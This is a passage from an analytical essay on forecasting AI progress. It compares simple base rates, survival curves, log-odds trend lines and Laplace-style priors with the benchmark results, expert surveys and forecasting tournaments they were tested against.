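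The rule should also specify the version of the measure and what happens if METR changes its tasks or Epoch AI refits its index. It should include a spread, based on the error band for trend lines and widened for measurement error, so that people who forecast a probability distribution have one to beat.

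## How fast do AI benchmarks saturate, and is that a usable base rate?

A forecaster can assume that a new benchmark will take about as long to saturate as earlier ones did. The alternative of extending a straight line through past scores doesn't work well, because a new benchmark has too few of them and the best score can't rise above 100%.

### Building the base rate

The forecaster chooses a set of benchmarks, decides what counts as saturation, and records how many months each benchmark took to saturate after release. Leaving out benchmarks that haven't saturated yet makes saturation look faster than it is, because slow benchmarks are the most likely to be left out. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They solve it with a survival curve, which counts each case for as long as it was observed.

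The table covers six benchmarks and treats a best published score of at least 90% as saturation.

| Benchmark | Content | Release | First score of 90% | Months observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | September 2020 | December 2023 | 39 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | October 2021 | March 2023 | 17 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | November 2023 | November 2025 | 24 |
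| SWE-bench Verified | Software problems | August 2024 | June 2026 | 22 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | January 2025 | Not yet (74.2%) | 22 |
| Remote Labor Index | Paid freelance projects | October 2025 | Not yet (41.3%) | 13 |

The two unfinished scores come from Anthropic's November 2026 product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. June 2026 is the latest possible date for SWE-bench Verified, because the record was 80.9% at the end of 2025 and Towards AI's *Claude Fable 5 Arrived, Then the US Government Took It Offline* gives a score of 95% that June.

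The curve starts at 100%. Each time a benchmark saturates, we multiply the share still unsaturated by:

1 − (benchmarks saturating that month ÷ benchmarks still under observation)

The Remote Labor Index leaves the count at 13 months because it has not yet saturated, so five benchmarks remain. GSM8K saturates at 17 months, which reduces the estimated share of benchmarks still unsaturated to 4/5, or 80%. SWE-bench Verified, one of the four left, saturates at 22 months, which reduces the share to 60%. Humanity's Last Exam, also unsaturated, then leaves the count. GPQA Diamond, one of the last two, saturates at 24 months, which halves the share to 30%. The estimated chance of saturation within two years is therefore 70%, and the median time is 24 months. Ignoring the two benchmarks that left the count would have given 75%, and counting them as not saturating within two years would have given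 50%.

Six benchmarks are too few for a reliable estimate. ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra saturated it within eight months. Adding that one benchmark raises the estimated chance of saturation within a year from zero (none of six) to 14% (one of seven).

Time to saturation also depends on how saturation is defined. The website Live in the Future dates GSM8K's saturation to about 2024, three years after its release instead of 17 months. The site's median time to saturation for benchmarks launched after 2020 is about two years, but its list includes only benchmarks that had already saturated.

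### What the large studies counted

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva et al., 2022) collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in language and computer vision. Only 51% had results from three or more different dates. For benchmarks with longer histories, Ott and colleagues sorted 1,079 curves of record scores by shape. About 43% rose steadily, 35% rose early and then flattened, and 22% stayed flat before a sudden jump.

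The 35% isn't a saturation rate, because a curve can flatten when models reach the ceiling, when the technology is stuck or when researchers lose interest, and sorting by shape can't distinguish these causes. Some curves also jumped after a long flat period, so a forecaster can't assume that scores on a stalled benchmark will stay flat.

The largest recent study uses a statistical definition. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks and asked whether the five best models' scores were too close together to separate:

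R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

saturation index = e^(−R²)

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, the threshold for high saturation. The share was 42.9% for benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% for those more than five years old, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This index is a poor guide to when scores will reach a ceiling, because it uses the best score so far in place of the ceiling. It also assumes large errors, because Akhtar and colleagues base the standard error on the square root of the number of questions to stop huge benchmarks from dominating the results. A benchmark with 500 questions and a best score of 80% would count as saturated if the top five models were within about 7 points of one another. By our calculation, the Remote Labor Index would have scored 0.88 at its launch, when five leading agents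 completed between 0.8% and 2.5% of the projects. Akhtar and colleagues call such a case stagnation, but the index does not distinguish it from saturation.

The age groups also come from a single snapshot, so they are not a survival curve. Benchmarks taken from developers' reports had to appear in at least five reports. Old benchmarks that developers had dropped because they were too easy were likely to be missing, which would make saturation among old benchmarks look rarer than it was.

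The study is more useful for deciding which past cases are similar. Private benchmarks saturated about as often as public ones, although only four of the 60 were private. Multiple-choice benchmarks did not saturate more than those with open answers. Benchmarks written by experts held up better than others of similar age. Larger benchmarks also had lower saturation, but this is partly an effect of the formula, since more questions mean a smaller standard error.

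### A straight line with a ceiling

Once a benchmark has some history, a forecaster can extend its trend without passing 100% by converting the score p into log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

In log-odds, a score of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 98.8% becomes 4.4, so the rise from 90% to 98.8% counts as much as the rise from 50% to 90%. A straight line in log-odds is an S-shaped curve in percentages. With the ceiling set at 100%, this curve is as simple to fit as a straight line.

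The record on SWE-bench Verified rose from 55% in November 2024 to 80.9% in December 2025. The table extends that rise in both ways.

| Target date | Line in percentage points | Line in log-odds | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 93% | 88% | 95% |
| December 2026 | 105% | 93% | – |

The plain line's forecast was closer than the log-odds line's at six months, but it exceeded 100% at twelve. The log-odds line always stays between 0% and 100%, but it can still be badly wrong if it is fitted to too short a period. Extending only the rise from 55% to 62% in December 2024 would have given 98% for the end of 2025, which is 17 points too high.

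Past scores don't clearly favour a straight line or an S-curve. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) fitted a straight line and two kinds of S-curve to the record scores on five benchmarks, then compared the fits using a measure that penalises extra parameters. An S-curve fitted clearly better for GPQA Diamond and slightly better for MMLU and HumanEval, a coding benchmark. The straight line fitted better for GSM8K and for MATH, a set of competition problems. Each fit used only 7 to 10 points, and Krakauer did not test them on later data.

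*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared six models on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The gaps between models were about the same size on both tests in log-odds, but about 1.3 times as large on MMLU-Pro in percentage points. This suggests that log-odds are the better unit for comparing an old benchmark with its replacement. But with six models, the comparison could reliably detect a difference in gap size only if it was about 25% or larger, and it did not test how scores change over time.

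Faulty questions complicate both lines because they can put the real ceiling below 100%. If 6% of the answer keys are wrong, a model that gets everything right scores 94%. The forecaster can replace the 1 in the log-odds formula with 0.94, but has to know the ceiling first, and estimates of it can be wrong. Krakauer's curve for GPQA Diamond levels off at 92%, but a model has since scored 94.1%. His curve for HumanEval levels off at 104%, which is impossible.

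According to Akhtar and colleagues, OpenAI found that many of the SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed had tests that rejected correct solutions. Scores still reached 95%, perhaps partly because models had seen the relevant code in training. A ceiling of 100% is therefore the safer default for a naive baseline, even if it is slightly too high.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects such as animations, floor plans and product designs. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compared each agent's work with the professional's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

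For several months after the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* launched, a no-change forecast looked very accurate. Scale AI's RLI leaderboard gives Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a score of 4.2%. Claude Fable 5 then reached 15.8% in July, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November. By then, a no-change forecast made at the launch was almost 39 points too low.

Mazeika and colleagues also had evaluators compare pairs of agents' work. These comparisons showed an early sign of progress, because newer models did steadily better even though nearly all of them still failed.

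At launch, the benchmark had no trend to extend. Time horizons wouldn't have helped either, because the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* found that agents did not fail more often on projects that had taken professionals longer. A forecaster could still have used a saturation base rate. Epoch AI's range of one to three years gives three possible dates for reaching 90%, and a straight line in log-odds from the starting score to 90% on each date gives a forecast for any month in between. The table applies this rule to three benchmarks.

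| | Remote Labor Index, November 2026 | SWE-bench Verified, December 2025 | Humanity's Last Exam, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 2.5% | 55% | 9% |
| 90% one year after release | 94% | 96% | Over 99% |
| 90% two years after release | 38% | 81% | 86% |
| 90% three years after release | 18% | 73% | 61% |
| Actual | 41.3% | 80.9% | 74.2% |

The two-year version was very close on two benchmarks and 12 points too high on the third. On SWE-bench Verified, it was also more accurate than the 2024–25 survey's median forecast of 88%, although some of those forecasters had cited fast saturation themselves. However, this test is generous because nobody fixed the rule's two years and 90% in advance. The range of outcomes also matters more than the central estimate. For the Remote Labor Index, the base rate gave a range of 18% to 94%, so a forecaster could have used it to predict a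 large rise but not how large.

By July 2026, forecasters could extend a trend from the record scores of 2.5% and 15.8%. A straight line gave 22% for November, and a log-odds line gave 31%. The final score of 41.3% was closer to the log-odds forecast, but it came from a single model released on 9 November. The next-best score in Anthropic's table was 21.3%, so the straight line would probably have been almost exactly right if the question had closed a week earlier.

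The starting point is also uncertain, since 2.5% is only six completed projects. If the first agent had completed four or eight, the log-odds forecast for November would have been 35% or 29%, respectively.

Some of the rise came from better testing conditions. At launch, Scale AI allowed each agent $30 per project. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety was allowing $50, or $150 for Fable 5, along with up to 24 hours per project and a second agent to criticise the work. The center did not measure how much these changes added to scores. US export controls interrupted its test of Fable 5. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), the first published score of 16.1% covered only 218 projects and would have been 14.6% if the model had failed the rest.

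The choice of grader matters even more. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on earlier models. The judge accepted GPT-5.5's work on 17.9% of the projects, while human evaluators accepted it on 6.3%. A forecast question that didn't specify human grading could therefore resolve at nearly three times the intended value.

### Which benchmarks get counted

Benchmarks often become well known because scores on them are rising. Hong, Burnham and Bye note in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that builders often calibrate benchmarks to what the best AI can almost do and choose tasks that are easy to grade. A base rate from such benchmarks is fair for another benchmark of the same kind, but probably too fast for a task that nobody chose with current AI in mind. Even the Remote Labor Index consists of well-defined, fairly self-contained projects, so Brand and Burnham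 warn in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) that a high score would not mean AI could do whole jobs.

Abandoned benchmarks are harder to handle. A survival curve can include each one up to its last result, but this assumes it would have gone on to saturate at the same rate as the others. The curve will overstate how fast benchmarks saturate if researchers gave up because nothing worked, and understate it if they moved on because the benchmark was nearly solved.

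To see how much this matters, we can add two imaginary benchmarks, both abandoned after a year, to the six in the first table. The estimated chance of saturation within two years would be 78% if they had saturated when researchers dropped them, and 46% if they could never have saturated. The real uncertainty could be larger, since about half the benchmarks that Ott and colleagues collected had results from fewer than three dates.

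Benchmark builders also respond to saturation by making harder tests. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) says they can no longer rely on text-only questions that are easy to grade and that human experts can answer within hours. It suggests adding images, much longer tasks, work that only a person can grade, or problems no human has solved.

Making a benchmark harder doesn't guarantee that it will take longer to saturate. MirrorCode, which Epoch AI built with METR, gives AI weeks to rebuild real programs from scratch, some tens of thousands of lines long. Two weeks after its launch, the best model scored 56%, according to the July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A forecaster who counts only the months since release would treat MirrorCode like the Remote Labor Index, which started at 2.5%. The log-odds path at least accounts for this difference,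 because it starts from each benchmark's actual score.

Some of the new designs have no maximum score, such as AlgoTune, which measures how much an AI can speed up numerical programs. Such a benchmark has no saturation date, and its scores can't be converted to log-odds, so the forecaster has to go back to extending a trend.

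## What can a forecast of when general AI arrives be compared with?

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated level. That level is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do any intellectual work at least as well as people can. A benchmark forecast can be scored on a fixed date, but there is no agreement that AGI exists, so the only outcome timeline forecasts can be scored against so far is that it has not yet arrived. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

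### Scoring "not yet"

The logarithmic score suits this situation because it needs only the probability a forecaster gave to what happened:

logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

A perfect score is 0, and there is no upper limit. Suppose that at the start of 2021 one forecaster gave AGI a 5% chance of arriving each year if it had not already arrived, and another gave it a 1% chance.

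| | 5% a year | 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Median arrival date | 2034 | 2089 |
| Probability of no AGI by the end of 2026 | 74% | 94% |
| Score for "not yet" at the end of 2026 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Score if AGI arrives in 2028 | 3.35 | 4.68 |

The 1% forecaster is slightly ahead. Someone who found the two forecasters equally credible in 2021 should now give the 1% forecaster a 56% chance of having the better distribution. Raising that to 95% would take more than 70 years without an arrival. An arrival in 2028 would put the 5% forecaster ahead, at odds of nearly 4 to 1.

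A strict no-change forecast gives AGI no chance of ever arriving, so it scores perfectly every year until AGI arrives and infinitely badly from then on.

### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen every day so far. His answer also works for things that have never happened. Assume that AGI has the same unknown chance of arriving each year, and that every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the start. After n years without success, the chance of another year without it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). When we multiply these chances over the next N years, most of the terms cancel, which leaves:

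chance of success within N years = N/(n + N + 1)

People usually date the field of AI from a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, so n is 70 at the end of 2026. The chance of AGI in the next ten years is then 10/81, or about 12%, and the chance for 2027 alone is 1/72, or 1.4%. At the end of 2020, the rule gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. At the end of 2026, it gives 12% for the same date, because it counts the six years in between only as six more failures, regardless of what AI became able to do in that time.

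Counting in years is arbitrary. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. The chance of one in the next ten years is 33% if we count the past as one decade, but 48% if we count it as ten years. They instead divide the time ahead by the total time, past and future, which gives 50% whatever unit we use. For AGI, with 70 years of data, their method gives 12.5% for the next ten years. This is almost the same as the result from counting in years, so the choice of unit hardly matters.

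A more serious problem is that Laplace's rule would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50% chance of success within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Ambitious research projects almost never go that fast. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, therefore replaces the initial 50% with a much lower figure. If the chance of success in the first year was 1/K, the simplest version of his formula is:

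chance of success within N years = N/(n + N + K − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where K is 2. Davidson chose K by looking at several kinds of similar cases, including 11 ambitious goals that scientists and engineers had achieved in a median of 75 years. He put the first-year chance between 1/1000 and 1/100, with a central estimate of 1/300. Using 1/300 instead of the 1/2 in Laplace's rule lowers the chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020, from 20% to 4%.

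The start date matters a great deal under Laplace's rule and much less under Davidson's version. The table shows the formula's results for the chance of AGI by 2036, again as seen from 2020. Davidson considered 2000 as a start date because computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable around then.

| First-year chance | Start in 1800 | Start in 1956 | Start in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
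| 1/2 (Laplace) | 7% | 20% | 43% |
| 1/100 | 5% | 9% | 12% |
| 1/300 | 3% | 4% | 5% |
| 1/1000 | 1% | 1% | 2% |

A forecaster who expected AGI to take centuries learns little from a few decades of failure, so the exact number of decades makes little difference.

Davidson also tried counting effort instead of years. He counted each 1% increase in the total work ever done by AI researchers as a new attempt at AGI in one version, and each 1% increase in the compute of the largest training run in another. Both quantities were growing fast, so the years to 2036 contained many attempts, and the central estimates rose to 8% for research work and 15% for compute. His overall estimate, which included a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, was 8% by 2036. Other assumptions he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

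Davidson set the weights by intuition and calls his inputs highly subjective, so his estimate is too elaborate to be a naive baseline, whereas Laplace's rule needs only a start date. Neither method uses evidence about how close AI already is to AGI, which Davidson acknowledges is the most important evidence for some people. Laplace's rule is therefore most useful for showing how much of a timeline forecast depends on such evidence.

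### The last forecast, unchanged

Another baseline is the forecaster's own previous forecast. If people revise honestly, nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next revision. A forecaster who is sure they will give AGI by 2036 a higher probability next year should raise the probability now. More precisely, today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold next year, weighted by how likely each one is. For example, a forecaster at 30% who sees a one-in-three chance of news that would raise this to 50% must expect to drop to 20% if that news doesn't come.

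This applies to the probability of AGI by a fixed year, but not to median dates. The 5% forecaster in the example above always has a median between 13 and 14 years away, so the median date moves a year later with every year that passes. Honest forecasters should expect their dates to move slightly later in years when AGI doesn't arrive. If someone's dates keep moving earlier, either the news has been surprising or they have been reacting to it too slowly.

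Older predictions tended to put human-level AI about the same number of years away, regardless of when they were made. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions that gave a date and found that over a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and those that had already failed.

Surveys of researchers provide dates from larger groups. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a poll from 2012 and 2013 in which experts gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. The best series of repeated surveys is in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues). These surveys asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and separately when they would be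 able to do every occupation.

| Survey | Even odds for all tasks | Even odds for all occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

A forecast that each survey would repeat the previous survey's date for all tasks was off by one year in 2022 and by 13 in 2023, with both revisions towards earlier dates. The date for all occupations moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier. Of the 18 individual tasks that researchers dated in the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys. The surveys therefore don't show that revisions reliably go one way.

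Extrapolating from the latest revision to the surveyed date would have given a terrible forecast. If the date had kept moving 13 years earlier each year, a 2025 survey would have given even odds that AI could do all tasks by 2021, four years before the survey.

The survey dates also depend heavily on how the questions are asked. In 2023, researchers asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50% gave a date 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities in fixed years gave answers that implied 34. The dates for AI doing every task and every occupation are about 70 years apart, even though an AI that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* adds that using the median of the answers instead of their average changes the result substantially. These problems affect the dates more than the changes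 between surveys, because the surveys asked nearly the same questions each time. The 2023 survey added researchers from four new publication venues, but their views were similar to the others', so the 13-year shift was probably real.

A cleaner test is to ask the same people twice. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the forecasts of 264 experts and superforecasters, who predicted AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026. Experts' average forecast rose by 0.20 levels and superforecasters' by 0.39. But individual changes were less one-sided, with 15% of participants raising their forecast by more than a level and 11% lowering it by more than a level.

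The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts more often. During 2025, after publishing *AI 2027*, its forecasters moved their dates later. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. In the summer, the group moved its dates slightly earlier again. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, had previously given this a 50% chance before 2029.

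Three revisions in a row went the same way, which would happen a quarter of the time if each direction were equally likely. The size of the November surprise is stronger evidence that the forecasts had been too confident. Lifland and colleagues used a METR report on Anthropic's rate of progress to estimate that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical pace. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. The estimate is rough, however. METR put the total speed-up at about 2 but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3.

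Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that over 18 months nearly all groups of forecasters expected slower progress than occurred. If that bias continues, their next revisions are predictable and they should move their dates earlier now. But one period of rapid progress can make everyone wrong in the same direction, so these errors are not independent evidence. The same objection applies to Sarma and colleagues' argument that the shift towards earlier dates is more convincing because surveys, prediction markets and compute models all show it. People using all three methods were reacting to the same news.

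### A threshold and a trend line

A forecaster can also choose an amount of compute that should be enough for AGI and work out when a trend line will reach it:

years until arrival = log(compute needed ÷ compute now) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

In a 2020 report known as Bio Anchors, Cotra used several biological comparisons to estimate the compute needed for general AI, and gave each a weight. She then used trends in spending, hardware prices and algorithmic efficiency to project how much effective compute a developer could afford each year. The resulting median forecast was in the 2050s.

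The comparisons produced an enormous range of estimates. Davidson, who used some of the same ones, estimated that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations over 30 years, and cited Cotra's estimate of 10^41 for all the nervous systems in the history of evolution. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations. Three years later, GPT-4 used about 20 times the brain estimate without becoming AGI, so that threshold was too low.

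Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares later estimates with the growth rates in Cotra's report and in a 2023 successor by Davidson. The main error was in algorithmic efficiency.

| Growth per year | Assumed | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

Cotra wrote that she spent the least time on this input. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 model had halved every 16 months, so efficiency grew about 1.7× a year. She chose a slower rate because she expected progress on a general system to be harder than on a narrow test. Later research found that efficiency improved much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like this, where researchers had already made the easiest gains.

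Suppose, for example, that AGI needs a trillion times the effective compute available in 2020. At the assumed growth rate, the trend line reaches that level in 2042. Correcting only algorithmic efficiency moves the date to 2033, and correcting both inputs moves it to 2032. With the sixfold yearly efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, the date would be 2029. By comparison, a threshold ten times higher would delay the 2032 date by only about a year. A similar recalculation of Davidson's 2023 model moved its date from 2043 to 2030.

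Astral Codex Ten concludes that the original date in the 2050s is no longer plausible. The assumed growth rates were clearly too low, but AGI hasn't arrived, so nobody can yet say that 2030 was a better forecast than 2053. Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the biological comparisons altogether, and faster growth in compute doesn't address his objection. The trend for a naive baseline is easy to specify, but there is no simple rule for setting the threshold.

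Lifland and colleagues' November forecast has the same structure but uses other quantities instead of compute. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste, its skill at judging which research is worth doing, gives a superhuman AI researcher by July or September 2027. Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and extending employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because much of the data comes from one company and covers a short period.

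### 2027 or 2050

In an April and May 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the expert panel's median date for AGI was 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100, so multiplying these probabilities by 80% gives a rough forecast without the assumption, of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. We can compare this forecast with Laplace's rule starting from the end of 2026.

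| AGI by | Expert panel | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 20% | 15% |
| 2050 | 40% | 25% |
| 2065 | 60% | 35% |
| 2100 | 80% | 51% |

Without the assumption, the panel's median falls in the late 2050s. The panel's forecast for 2039 is only 5 percentage points higher than that of a rule based solely on the facts that AI research began in 1956 and hasn't yet produced AGI.

The panel was also asked an unusual question, whether most panelists would agree that AGI exists, which is not quite the same as whether it will exist. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct how it reported an earlier question of this kind, according to a discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

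The panel defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. Lifland and colleagues' superhuman AI researcher is a narrower milestone, reached roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI.

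Their closest equivalent to AGI is AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. They give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. This definition requires more ability than the panel's, although it omits the cost limit and the vote, so definitions can't explain most of the gap. Timing may explain part of it, because the panel answered months before METR's report. Respondents to the 2024–25 survey by Binksmith and colleagues were already much closer to the early date, with a median of 2030 for AI better than humans at every cognitive task, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

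A forecast of such an early arrival can be tested much sooner than the panel's. If this stronger AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, a forecaster who gave it a 50% chance will have a logarithmic score of 0.69, compared with 0.01 for Laplace's rule. If it has arrived, the forecaster will still score 0.69, but the rule will score 4.3. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially, so a pause before the end of 2027 would prevent a fair test of their forecast.

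## Have tournaments and surveys on AI beaten simple rules?

Nobody can fully score a forecast of when general AI will arrive until it does, but many shorter-range forecasts about AI now have known outcomes. The most direct comparison with naive baselines comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters and the rest experts, answered questions about threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

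### The persuasion tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the participants' accuracy on these questions with that of two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individual forecasts. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

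The participants weren't bad forecasters by ordinary standards. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would be around the 3rd percentile. Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate.

The institute attributes the rules' success partly to the questions. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. For example, the superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million, about the same as in 2022, so a no-change forecast would have been almost exactly right. Participants also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did.

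They made the opposite mistake on AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to four outcomes that occurred. QuALITY tests whether a model understands long passages of text, and the International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading competition for school students.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
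| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold-medal standard by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A strict no-change forecast would have done even worse on these four questions, because it allows for no progress. Laplace's rule, using only the field's age counted from 1956, gives a 4.3% chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard by the end of 2025. That is nearly twice the probability that superforecasters gave.

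The published comparison pools all 38 questions, so it cannot show whether either rule beat the participants on AI alone. The no-change rule's advantage probably came mostly from questions outside AI, because participants expected too much change in climate technology and too little in AI. Some of the trend rule's advantage may have come from the AI questions.

The participants' longer-range forecasts also suggest that they put too little weight on AI trends. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts with the inputs to Epoch AI's Direct Approach, a model that forecasts when AI will transform the economy. Superforecasters expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by 6.4–11% a year, while Epoch AI's range was 34–91.4%. Over six years, 11% annual growth nearly doubles spending, while 34% multiplies it by nearly six. The superforecasters'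 figures for algorithmic progress implied that efficiency would improve by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6 a year, whereas Ho and colleagues later estimated a factor of about six.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Laplace's rule would have given AGI an 11% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, but that figure doesn't account for the requirement that Bostrom agree.

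### The 2021 contest

Forecasters underestimated AI in a 2021 contest organised by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley. He paid them to predict the record scores on several benchmarks in June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

When the forecasts were made, the record on MATH was 6.9%. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022, but the record reached 50.3%. They beat the no-change rule with a skill score of only 0.13. MATH had come out only that March, so there was no past trend to extend. On MMLU they predicted 57.1% and the record reached 67.5%, so they were again too low but closer than a forecast of no change.

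The contest also included a benchmark on which a no-change forecast beat the forecasters. The benchmark measured how well image classifiers resist tiny changes designed to fool them. The forecasters expected the record to rise from about 66% to 70.4%, but it stayed at about 66%.

For 2025, the forecasters expected a record of just over 50% on MATH, a level that models had nearly reached by June 2022. Barnett (2021) asked users of the forecasting website Metaculus a similar question in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*. The actual record at the start of 2025 was 94.8%, and Metaculus shows a community forecast of 95%. But the question stayed open until 1 January 2025, so the 95% probably reflects forecasts made near the end, when predicting no change would have been about as accurate.

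### The 2025 survey

The 2024–25 survey of 421 people gives a clearer test because nearly all its questions were about AI and had a one-year horizon. We can use figures from Epoch AI to score the median forecasts against a no-change forecast. Where the starting value changed or later proved out of date, the table uses the later value, which makes the no-change forecast harder to beat.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | No-change error | Forecast error | Skill score |
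|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 9.2 | 7.1 | 0.23 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 47 | 20 | 0.57 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 48.1 | 12.6 | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 16.7 | 0.7 | 0.96 |
| AI companies' revenue | $6.4bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 24 | 14.4 | 0.40 |
| Public concern | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.18 | 1.38 | −6.9 |

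OSWorld tests whether AI can do simple tasks on a computer. The revenue question covered the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Public concern is the share of Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem.

The median forecast beat the no-change forecast on revenue and all five benchmarks, though only narrowly on SWE-bench Verified. On public concern, the median forecast's error was about eight times that of the no-change forecast.

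The announcement of o3 raised the starting value on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%. It also raised the starting value on SWE-bench Verified, but barely changed the one on RE-Bench. The organisers updated the reference figures several weeks after the survey opened, and some respondents were clearly still reasoning from the old 55% on SWE-bench Verified. Ideally we would compare each forecast with the best score known on the day the respondent made it.

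FrontierMath shows how much luck can affect a single result. The median forecast of 40% was almost exactly right, but forecasts made before o3 had a median about 30% below the final result and those made afterwards had one about 10% above it, so combining them cancelled out much of the error. The starting value of 24% also came from OpenAI's own test, whereas Epoch AI, which measured the outcome, had found at most 18.7% for o3.

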